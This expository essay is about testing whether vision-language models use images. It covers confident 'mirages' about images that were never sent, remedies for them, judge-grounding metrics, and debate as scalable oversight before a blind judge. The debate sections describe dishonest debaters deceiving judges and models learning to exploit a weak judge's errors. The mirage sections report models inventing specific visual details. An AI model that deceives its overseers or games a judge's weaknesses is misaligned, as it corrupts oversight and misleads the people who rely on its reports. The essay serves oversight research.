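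When models disagree, the engineer still has to find out which one is right, and taking a vote is risky. The best model was right but outvoted on 1.5% to 6.5% of Bugaud's questions, depending on the set, even though the vote gave more accurate models more weight. In the study of Colombian law, a majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The engineer could have the models argue for their answers, or have someone check the scene. If even one model reports that the supply valve is open, the mechanic should check the valve by hand before touching the casing, however many others report that it is closed.

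## Removing or changing the image to see whether the answer changes

Three models can agree that the supply valve is closed without using the image, if all three copied the maintenance log. The engineer can test for this by asking the same question with a different image. If the answer stays the same when it should have changed, it did not depend on the image.

How much this test reveals depends on the replacement picture. Suppose the log lists the supply valve as closed, and the reports could come from any of three models. The first copies the log. The second also copies the log but declines to answer when the picture is black. The third reports the valve's state based on the lever in the picture.

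| Picture sent to the model | Copies the log | Copies the log unless the picture is black | Reads the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live feed, valve closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Black picture | Closed | Declines | Declines |
| A corridor | Closed | Closed | Declines |
| The same room, valve open | Closed | Closed | Open |

The black picture exposes only the model that always copies the log. The corridor and the open valve expose both copiers.

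An answer can also change by chance, because models usually generate text partly at random. The engineer should therefore ask several times with each picture and check that the answers differ more between pictures than for the same picture.

### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with ten in each of 20 categories, including medical scans, licence plates, paintings and circuit diagrams. The prompts didn't mention that an image was missing. Another model, GPT-5, then checked whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage.

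The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average across the categories, all of them confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time. Course notes from the University of Virginia give rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a microscope slide as kidney, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and each listed structures as evidence. Comparing models would expose mirages like these, because two models rarely invent the same specific detail. The comparison would not help when the models share an expectation, for example that a valve mentioned in a maintenance log is closed.

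Asadi and colleagues also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as researchers often do in evaluations. Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. This instruction implies that there is visual evidence, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

The companies' chat apps produced fewer mirages than their programming interfaces. When the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question, the apps' rates rose to similar levels. Software that forwards pictures from the pump room might add a line like this to every request, even when the picture failed to load.

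In medical cases, the mirages were biased towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of absent image, including a heart trace, a brain scan and a photograph of a mole. Each prompt included a line stating that one image was attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together were more common, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A failed upload could therefore lead to an urgent referral for a healthy patient, and nothing in the report would show that the model had no image.

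### Newer models

The evidence on newer, more capable models is less direct. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, 1,116 questions about laboratory images, with and without the images. They also recorded when a model acknowledged that necessary visual evidence was missing. But their prompt asked for an answer, so an answer given without the images may have been a deliberate guess rather than a mirage.

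Anthropic tests its models for a similar failure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Anthropic reports that the model avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases. These prompts aren't specifically about images, so we can't compare the result with Phantom-0, but it suggests that a model can often notice a missing input.

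### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also ran ordinary image benchmarks without the images. They define the *mirage score* as

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}} \times 100\%$$

Four models averaged between 70% and 80% across six benchmarks. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

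These figures sound as if the models owed three quarters of their success to the text, but the score makes no allowance for luck. Suppose each question has four options, and a model is right 45% of the time without the image and 60% with it. Its mirage score is 45/60, or 75%. Random picks would be right 25% of the time, and subtracting that from both figures gives

$$\frac{45 - 25}{60 - 25} = \frac{20}{35} \approx 57\%$$

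The correction matters even more for yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks. A model that scores 70% with the image and guesses at random without it has a mirage score of 71%, even though it got no information from the text.

Correcting for guessing can also change which source of information seems more important. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with four options, GPT-5.1 was right 48% of the time without the images and 76% with them. It appears to have gained 48 points from the text and only 28 from the images, but guessing alone would earn 25 of those 48 points, which leaves 23 for the text.

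Even a corrected score doesn't show that a model ignores the images it receives. Someone who knows pump rooms could often guess a valve's position from the maintenance schedule, but would still look at the valve if they could. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. Comparing the two answers to each question gives more detailed but still indirect evidence. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which trains classifiers on a model's internal activations, uses this comparison to label answers as mirages. It calls the label a proxy because, when the image is present, the output alone isn't enough to tell whether an answer is a mirage.

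The clearest evidence that a model can do well on an image benchmark without seeing the images comes from Asadi and colleagues. They removed the images from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, and trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 of its questions and answers. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. On questions it had not been trained on, it outscored all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were comparable to those of models that had the images, and people sometimes could not tell them from the reference explanations.

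This result means that a model can score highly and explain its answers fluently without looking at the image. The small model had learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions and options were written. That doesn't mean a model can diagnose patients without their X-rays, because a real patient doesn't come with four options. Similarly, if the supply valve was closed in 95% of past photographs, a model that always reports "closed" will be 95% accurate on them. An engineer who sees that figure in a supplier's brochure should ask what the model scored with the pictures removed.

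Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models and three benchmarks, this left only 23% to 26% of the questions. Luck alone would account for much of the loss, because if three models guess independently among four options, at least one is right on about 58% of the questions ($1 - 0.75^3$).

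The questions left after cleaning also tend to be ones that models guess wrong. On the remaining questions from a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from picking randomly among five options. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned benchmarks only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and this result is a good reason not to treat the scores as a measure of how well a model sees.

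### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

This is surprising, because both prompts gave the model the same question and no image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from what the question states when told that the image is missing, but otherwise behaves as if it had an image and describes one that would fit the question. In doing so, it may draw on patterns in the benchmark that it would not cite as reasons for a guess. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which supports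 this explanation.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not examine the model's internal workings. They also compared the two prompts on only one model, and the prompt to guess also asked it to write down its reasons, which may have affected its accuracy. Whatever the cause, telling a model that the image is missing can lead a test to underestimate how much the model could answer without it, so the engineer should send the black picture with exactly the usual wording.

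### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn. Ordinary training penalises a model for giving low probability to the correct answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best model that ignores the image has an average penalty of $H(A \mid Q)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. The best model that uses the image has a penalty of $H(A \mid Q, V)$. Using the image therefore saves

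$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

Suppose the picture always shows whether the valve is open, so the second term is zero. If half of the training pictures show a closed valve, a model that ignores the pictures has a penalty of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If 95% show a closed valve, a model that ignores the pictures and always gives "closed" a probability of 95% has a penalty of about 0.20. Training puts much less pressure on the model to learn to read the lever in the second case.

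In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues used, access to the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain.

Training experiments show what happens when a model can get answers more easily from text than from an image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes a model that received a caption with each training image, so it could read the answers from the caption. It earned nearly the full reward, but when tested with the image alone, its score on a visual task had risen by only 0.12, compared with 0.32 for a model trained on the same images without captions. A third model, trained with a grey canvas in place of every image, gained essentially nothing. On a set of geometry problems, however, training without images had produced much of the usual gain. A model that trains with the maintenance log in its prompt could learn to read the log instead of the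 valve.

Ordinary training also contains no examples of missing or mismatched images, so a model doesn't learn how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills in the most likely image given the question. This might explain the bias towards disease, because people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something wrong.

### Training models to decline

Their remedy, called TIDE, adds the missing examples in two stages:

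1. The part of the model that passes image information to the language model learns to match each question with its correct image rather than with wrong ones.
2. The language model then sees each question with four images. It learns to answer when the image is correct, and to decline when the image is black, when it is a different image of the same kind, and when it comes from another subject area.

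The training set had 3,000 questions. Ahmed and colleagues applied the method to ten openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They trained some models more than once, with different random starting points, for a total of 15 trained versions. They tested these on 1,000 new questions, each with the same four kinds of image. The models gave mirages for 45% to 88% of the black and wrong images before training, and for 3% to 18% afterwards. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

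| Image | What went wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Answered anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From another subject area | Answered anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Answered anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the drawback, wrong refusals, which ranged from 3.5% to 25% over the four runs. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of the correct images, and its accuracy on them dropped from 52.9% before training to 35.9%. An engineer who gets refusals for almost half of the pictures may go back to trusting the log.

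The absolute rates are probably too high. A model labelled the mirages, and when people checked a sample of 420 answers, they confirmed only about 60% of its mirage labels. The people's labels still put the versions they checked in the same order as the model's labels did.

What the models learned depended closely on the training examples. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training with only correct and black images removed mirages on black images, but the model gave mirages for 91.6% of wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the overall mirage rate at 77%. A developer who tests only with black images could therefore wrongly conclude that a model no longer produces mirages, when it has only learned to recognise black images.

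Mirages can be reduced without retraining. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a separate detector that measures how well the image matches the question and withholds the answer if the match is poor. Across 14 models with mirage rates between 57% and 75%, the detector reduced the rate to 7.5%. Instructing the model to abstain can also work, but it has a bigger drawback. In Ahmed and colleagues' comparison, the instruction reduced mirages to 7% but also caused the model to decline 38% of the correct images.

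None of this would detect the frozen feed. Yesterday's picture shows the right room and valve, so it matches the question, and a model trained to decline when the two don't match should still answer. Only something like a visible clock could reveal that the picture is old, and the training included no such examples.

### Judges that miss a change

The engineer could also have a second model look at each picture and score the first model's report. Developers already use such judges to filter training data and reward models during training. But the judge might also ignore the picture and give the highest score to whichever report sounds best, so it needs the same test.

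Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, examine a common version of the test. Suppose a picture shows the lever across the pipe, and a report states that the lever lies along it. The judge should reject the report. Someone then edits the picture so that the lever does lie along the pipe. The report hasn't changed but is now true, so the judge should accept it. Khanbayov and Kurban's *Verdict Grounding Score*, or VGS, is

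$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is how often the verdict changes after such an edit, and $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ is how often it changes after an alteration that shouldn't affect it, such as saving the file again. A judge whose verdict doesn't depend on the image scores 0.

A judge can look at the edited picture and still miss the edit. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an essential part from the object in each of 118 pictures, such as the engines of an aeroplane, and asked ten models whether the part was visible. The models correctly reported the part as present in at least 93% of the original pictures, but noticed that it was gone in only 44% to 75% of the edited ones. Even when the researchers told the models that an object detector had failed to find the part, the best result was 82%.

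A judge will give the same verdict as before if it misses the edit or if it never looked at the image. VGS is low in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Khanbayov and Kurban separate the two with a second measure that doesn't change the picture. The judge scores two reports about the original picture, one correct and one with a single visual error. The *grounded-error detection rate* (GEDR) is how often the correct report scores higher. If the two reports are equally plausible as text, a judge that ignores the picture can't have a GEDR above one half, so a higher rate shows that the judge uses the picture.

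Their main theorem combines the two measures. Let $\pi_1$ be the chance that the judge correctly reads the relevant detail in the original picture, and $\pi_2$ the chance that it does so in the edited one. Under the theorem's assumptions, GEDR equals $\pi_1$ and $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ equals $\pi_2$, so

$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (\text{GEDR} - \text{VGS}) - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

For example, suppose a judge has a GEDR of 0.80 and changes its verdict after 45% of the edits and 5% of the harmless alterations. Its VGS is 0.40, so it appears to use the picture less than half the time. The formula gives $0.80 - 0.40 - 0.05 = 0.35$. The judge reads the detail correctly in 80% of the original pictures and 45% of the edited ones, so missed edits account for most of its low score.

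The theorem also shows that, as long as editing doesn't make the detail easier to read, VGS can underestimate how well a judge reads the original pictures but not overestimate it. An auditor who relies on VGS alone therefore risks discarding a usable judge.

These conclusions rest on three assumptions that the pump room doesn't fully meet. The verdict depends on the picture only through one detail, the two reports are equally plausible without the picture, and the judge never misreads the original picture as showing exactly what the false report claims. The third assumption can fail in the pump room because a valve is either open or closed, so any misreading of it matches the false report. A judge that reads levers backwards would change its verdict after every edit and have a perfect VGS, while being wrong every time. Its GEDR would be 0, which is another reason to measure both.

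Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four sets of pictures. GEDR was at least as high as VGS in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and set. On the two larger sets, the typical judge detected only about 54% of the edits to details that it could read in the original. In six combinations, VGS was below 0.20 but GEDR was above 0.5, so an auditor would have been wrong to conclude from the low VGS that the judge ignored the picture.

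In the most extreme of these, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every visual error in a set of science questions and still had a VGS of 0. That set had only 22 pictures, and the zero may not mean that the model missed the edits. Khanbayov and Kurban found that on this set, a judge's score could change after an edit without crossing the threshold between rejecting and accepting. A GEDR just above one half also deserves caution, because the highest detection rate was 0.64 when they ran five of the judges without pictures. With so few pictures, though, this may have been chance.

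Eight of the nine judges were older models. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the highest average on both measures, with a VGS of 0.70 and a GEDR of 0.87, so better vision may reduce the problem.

The same experiment shows why a black picture is a poor test of a judge. Four commercial judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the picture was replaced with a black one, but in only 57% when it was replaced with a different picture. They seem to have reacted partly to whether there was a picture at all. Four openly available judges changed their verdicts less often for black pictures (24%) than for different ones (41%).

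### What the engineer can change

All of these tests need control over what the model receives. If a contractor runs the model and sends the engineer finished reports, the engineer can't swap the picture and has to trust the contractor's results.

An engineer who does control the input could replace the live feed with a stored picture of the same room in which the supply valve is open. If the report changes from "closed" to "open", it depended on the picture. But the drain valve may also be in a different position in the stored picture, or the indicator lamp may be lit, and either of those could have changed the report. To rule this out, someone would have to edit only the supply valve's lever, but they would have to find the lever in the picture first and could then read its position without the model. A colleague could still make this edit once on old photographs to learn how the model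 usually behaves.

Changing the file also leaves the camera untested. If the feed is frozen, the report will still change when the engineer swaps the picture, even though nothing in the room can affect it. To test the whole chain, the mechanic could shut off the pump, then open and close the supply valve several times while leaving the drain valve alone, and the engineer could check whether the reports change to match. This would expose a frozen feed, a report copied from the log, a mix-up over "left", and a model that reads levers backwards. But this test requires a mechanic at the valve, and the engineer could just ask him instead.

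## Debate before a judge who cannot see the image

If two models disagree about the supply valve and there is no mechanic to ask, the engineer can have them hold a *debate*, in which two parties defend different answers to a question and reply to each other before a judge picks an answer. The engineer would be a *blind judge*, a person or model that must decide a question about an image from other parties' statements alone. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer.

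In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to check. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", so a debater does best by being honest. No model could argue well in ordinary language in 2018, so they tested the idea by showing the debaters a picture and hiding it from the judge.

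### A digit revealed pixel by pixel

The pictures were handwritten digits, white on black, and each game went like this:

1. Both debaters see the digit, but the judge doesn't.
2. One debater claims the correct digit and the other claims a wrong one.
3. They take turns revealing one white pixel at a time, until the judge has four or six.
4. The judge scores how well the pixels fit each of the two claimed digits, and the higher score wins.

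The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had already trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, using the judge's scores, so the dishonest debater could look for pixels that would mislead this judge.

| Pixels the judge receives | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, the liar can change its claim | Debate, the liar commits to one digit |
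|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a demanding measure because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the picture as a loss if the dishonest debater won any of them.

Debate works here because a debater can choose which pixel to show but can't change its colour, so the judge always sees real pieces of the scene. When six pixels are revealed, the honest debater chooses three and an opponent trying to mislead the judge chooses the other three, yet the judge does far better than with six random pixels. Irving and colleagues state that debate works only if what the debaters reveal can't be a lie. For example, two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

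Committing to a claim in advance matters almost as much. A dishonest debater that can wait to see which pixels are revealed can choose whichever wrong digit fits them. The engineer should therefore have each model state its whole claim, including which valve it means, before either presents any evidence.

In most of the lies that succeeded, the dishonest debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. The strokes of a 5 nearly fit inside an 8, so revealing its white pixels does little to rule out an 8. The honest debater could have won by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules allowed only white pixels to be revealed. Debaters must therefore be able to give evidence that something is absent as well as evidence that something is present.

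Debate can also reduce a claim about a huge scene to a claim about one small piece of it. Irving and colleagues explain this with a dispute about how many prime numbers lie below some limit, but the method works equally well for a wall of 1,024 valves. One debater claims that 300 are closed and gives a count for each half of the wall. If the total is wrong, at least one half's count must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and after ten splits they disagree about a single valve. The judge only has to add numbers and look at that valve. This requires an opponent who knows where the error is, and someone still has to show the judge the last valve.

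### Two sighted models and a judge with only their words

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) used a judge that could not see the images, a text-only model with 32 billion parameters. The debaters were four openly available vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The questions came from the benchmarks MME (yes-or-no questions about pictures), MMMU (university-level questions), and MathVista (mathematical questions).

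In most earlier experiments, researchers told each debater which answer to defend. Here the models defended only answers they had actually given, so a pair had something to debate only when its answers differed. For models $A$ and $B$ and a set of questions $\mathcal{D}$, the *disagreement set* is

$$\{x \in \mathcal{D} : y_A(x) \neq y_B(x)\}$$

where $y_A(x)$ is the answer that model $A$ gives to question $x$. Each model also wrote a description of the picture. In the first round, the two models listed observations that supported their answers. In the second, each read the transcript, identified where they disagreed, and replied. The judge received the question, both descriptions and the transcript.

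The judge's instructions came from research on assessing arguments. The judge rated each observation from 1 to 3 for relevance, for acceptability (whether it made sense and fitted the debater's other observations) and for credibility (mainly how detailed it was). It dropped every observation that scored below 3 on any of these, checked the rest against the same debater's description of the picture, and then chose an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it could choose an answer that neither debater had defended. All of these checks compare text with other text or with common sense.

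The table gives accuracy on the disagreement sets.

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 28.6 points |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 21.0 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 13.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 5.5 points |

All four models end up with about the same accuracy because a debate produces one verdict for both sides. Molmo-O gains the most because it was usually wrong when it disagreed with another model, and the judge often replaced its answer with a better one. Qwen2.5-VL was already right in most of its disagreements, so the judge had fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers it could wrongly reject. Someone who knew that Qwen2.5-VL was the best of the four could have accepted its answers without a debate and been right 55% of the time. Debate would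 have raised that by 5.5 points, and consultancy alone by 4.9.

In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. In debate, the models convinced the judge about as often as they were right, so having an opponent helped even though neither side could prove anything.

One published verdict suggests how a blind judge can catch a false report. The question was whether a picture showed fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. One debater counted two grey cars and one minivan but concluded that there were fewer cars, and its description of the picture mentioned only clouds and sky. A judge can reject this argument without seeing the picture because it contradicts itself. But 7-billion-parameter models contradict themselves more than the best current models do, and a consistent false report would be much harder for a blind judge to catch.

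Some of the improvement may also come from the judge's own abilities. The judge was a larger model trained for step-by-step reasoning. Asadi and colleagues found that models can answer many benchmark questions about images from the text alone, so the judge may sometimes have worked out the answer from the question and ignored both debaters.

The verdicts were still useful for training. Adhikari and Lapata trained an older model, LLaVA-1.5, on explanations taken from the verdicts, and its average accuracy on benchmarks it was not trained on rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. Training on explanations from consultancy instead lowered it to 43.4%.

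### Mistakes that both models make

All of these figures leave out questions on which both models gave the same answer. If they gave the same wrong answer, there was no debate and the judge never received the question.

In the earlier dial example, where 5% of photographs mislead every model in the same way, two models disagree on about 92 of 1,000 photographs and agree on a wrong setting for about 51. Each model alone makes about 97 mistakes. A perfect judge of the debates would reduce that to about 52, and a judge that is right in 60% of debates, close to the rate Adhikari and Lapata found, would reduce it to about 88.

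The engineer could have a second model argue against every answer, even when it agrees, so that the judge hears objections to mistakes both models share. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this, called open debate, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The first model chose which answer to defend. When it chose a wrong answer, judges noticed much more often than in consultancy, where a single model argued for its chosen answer without an opponent. When it chose the correct answer, judges were somewhat less accurate than in consultancy because they sometimes believed the opponent.

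Requiring a model to oppose a reading could have serious drawbacks when the judge cannot see the image. If the reading of the dial is correct, the model may have no true objection and will probably invent one. If the reading is wrong, the model may re-examine the image and find the reflection that misled both models, but the judge can't tell this objection from an invented one without some way to check.

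### Quotations from a hidden story

Debates about hidden text solved this problem by letting debaters prove part of what they said. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters read a science-fiction story and argued about a question on it before a human judge who hadn't read it. Each turn could include up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew the words came from the story. A round could reveal at most about 1.8% of the text.

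The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which the expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers traced 52% of the errors in consultancy to experts who kept the relevant evidence from the judge. A genuine quotation can mislead a judge who can't see that the next line reverses its meaning, but in a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that line. With GPT-4 as the debater, though, debate did no better than consultancy.

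In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got a clear benefit from AI debaters by generating several arguments per turn and keeping the most persuasive one. A tool compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly.

| Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
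| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges did worse when they received arguments without quotations, because experts defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges did best with quotations alone. The debaters' own reasoning helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

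Khan and colleagues provide the best evidence on what a blind judge loses when it has only words. They limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence and warn that without it, a dishonest debater could make up another version of the story. Even with a tool that marked unverified quotations, AI judges sometimes believed them.

Earlier experiments with the same kind of question had found that debate didn't help. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their better result to longer debates, a judge who could not read any of the story, and the judge's freedom to ask questions. The explanation about questions is doubtful, since Khan and colleagues' human judges were no more accurate when they could ask them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates* also describes a known weakness of debate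 called *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater can't point out the mistake in a few words.

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to other kinds of question. When the judge could not read the source text, debate beat having the judge answer alone, but letting the judge read the text worked better still. They also tested MMMU's questions with pictures, where debate was not significantly better than no debate (p = 0.11). That result is weak evidence about blind judges, because the judge could see the pictures. The debaters were also copies of the judge, so they had no more information or ability than it did. The judge in *iMAD* (2025) can also see the pictures.

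### Weak judges in 2026

Two recent studies test whether debate helps a judge who is less capable than the debaters. In both, the judge lacks ability or knowledge rather than access to a text or picture.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. People first chose between two statements, then read the debate and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3%, worse than guessing, to 57.6%, slightly better than guessing, while consultancy made no significant difference. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance.

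Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. Two conditions held in those three pairings and failed in the other two:

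- The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, and not as testimony to summarise.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But the second condition is a problem for a judge who cannot see the image. A judge can check a claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through the program with that input, but a judge who has only the transcript cannot check a claim that the lever lies along the pipe, and can only compare what the two models say. The critic's first objection provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so an engineer with little time should check one good objection instead of asking for more argument.

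Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models trained with a weaker AI judge got better at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge's errors. If the judge can't see the picture, models can earn the same reward for a convincing but wrong description as for a correct one.

### What could count as a quotation from an image

A quotation from a text is useful because software can confirm that it is genuine, the judge can understand it without the rest of the text, and the opponent can add what it leaves out. Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial access to the image, or finding better ways to tie arguments to visual evidence. There are at least three candidates for such evidence.

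A *crop* is a small piece of the picture that trusted software copies from the file. It suits a judge who can see but can't look at everything, such as an engineer responsible for 500 cameras, but it is no use to a text-only model or a blind person with a phone. The software should also show where in the picture the crop came from. Otherwise a debater could present a genuine crop of the drain valve's lever as proof about the supply valve. Even with its location, a tight crop might leave out the label that identifies the valve, so the opponent must be allowed to show a wider one.

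The Molmo models can point at things in a picture by giving a pair of coordinates, called a *point*. Adhikari and Lapata count this as a kind of evidence, but their judge received only the numbers and could not look at the spot. A point helps show which object a debater means, though it doesn't prove what is there. Suppose one model claims the left valve is closed, another claims it is open, and each has to point at the valve it means. If the points are far apart, the models are probably talking about different valves and may both be right. A debater who has given a point also can't quietly switch valves later.

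A *measurement* lets a blind judge use a point in the image. A trusted tool examines the place a debater chooses and returns a number or a word, such as a colour or the text on a label. This could have helped in one of Adhikari and Lapata's sample debates, where two Molmo models argued about whether New Jersey or Georgia had more hospital beds per million people, based on a map that used darker shades for higher numbers. In the first round, one model claimed that Georgia was darker and the other that New Jersey was. In the second round, they swapped positions, so the judge had two statements for each state and neither debater had been consistent. A tool that reads the shade at one point in each state would have settled the argument.

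The most trustworthy measurements are those that give the least information about objects. Reading a pixel's colour hardly ever goes wrong, but it doesn't reveal whether a valve is closed. A tool that reports the angle between the lever and the pipe would answer the engineer's question, but it first has to find both, and may make the same mistake as the debaters. The engineer could test such a tool on old photographs with known answers, which is easier than testing everything a model might say in an argument.

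A judge who can touch the object can also check some of the debaters' claims by hand. A blind person assembling a desk organiser could require each debater to name something that can be found by touch, and then feel for it.

### Coherence and challenge in the pump room

The main objection to a blind judge is that it rewards the more coherent story, whether or not that story is true. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that a model can lead the judge to a false conclusion by eloquently describing things it has invented.

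How much coherence is worth depends on how often false reports lack it. Suppose that a report is as likely to be true as false, and that 95% of true reports pass the judge's checks. If 60% of false reports also pass, the chance that a report is true once it has passed is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.60} \approx 61\%$$

If the models get better at avoiding contradictions and 90% of their false reports pass, the figure falls to about 51%, which is barely better than chance.

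The usual reply is that the opponent in a debate asks questions, and each answer adds something that the liar must keep consistent, until the lie eventually breaks down. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie when they played an informal game of this kind, in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could reveal one pixel in total. In their example, the honest player describes the cat's green eye, and the liar calls it a blade of grass behind a dog. The honest player answers that grass would continue above or below the spot.

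Suppose the supply valve in the pump room is open. One model correctly reports that the lever lies along the pipe. The other claims that the lever lies across the pipe, so the valve is closed. The maintenance log also lists the valve as closed. Both accounts are relevant, detailed and consistent, and the log makes the false one sound, if anything, more sensible. The objection is correct in this case, because a judge who follows Adhikari and Lapata's criteria could easily prefer the false account.

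Challenging the second model does little at first. If the honest model asks which way the lever's handle points, the second can answer "towards the wall", which is where the handle would point on a closed valve. To lie about the lever, it only has to describe the same room with the lever turned, and everything else it reports can be true. The liar in Irving and colleagues' game had to keep inventing details, because a cat differs from a dog all over the photograph. The judge in that game also had more than consistency to go by, since the honest player could reveal a pixel once the argument had narrowed the dispute to one spot.

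The challenge works when it leads to something the engineer can check. The honest model might point out that water is flowing through the supply pipe. The other model must then either deny the flow, which the engineer can check on a flow meter, or claim that the water comes through a bypass, which the engineer can look for on the drawing. If the picture is available but the engineer hasn't seen it, the engineer could instead check a single crop of the lever, with its location. So the reply is partly right. Argument makes lying harder by forcing the liar to make more claims, but this helps a blind judge only if the judge can check at least one of them.

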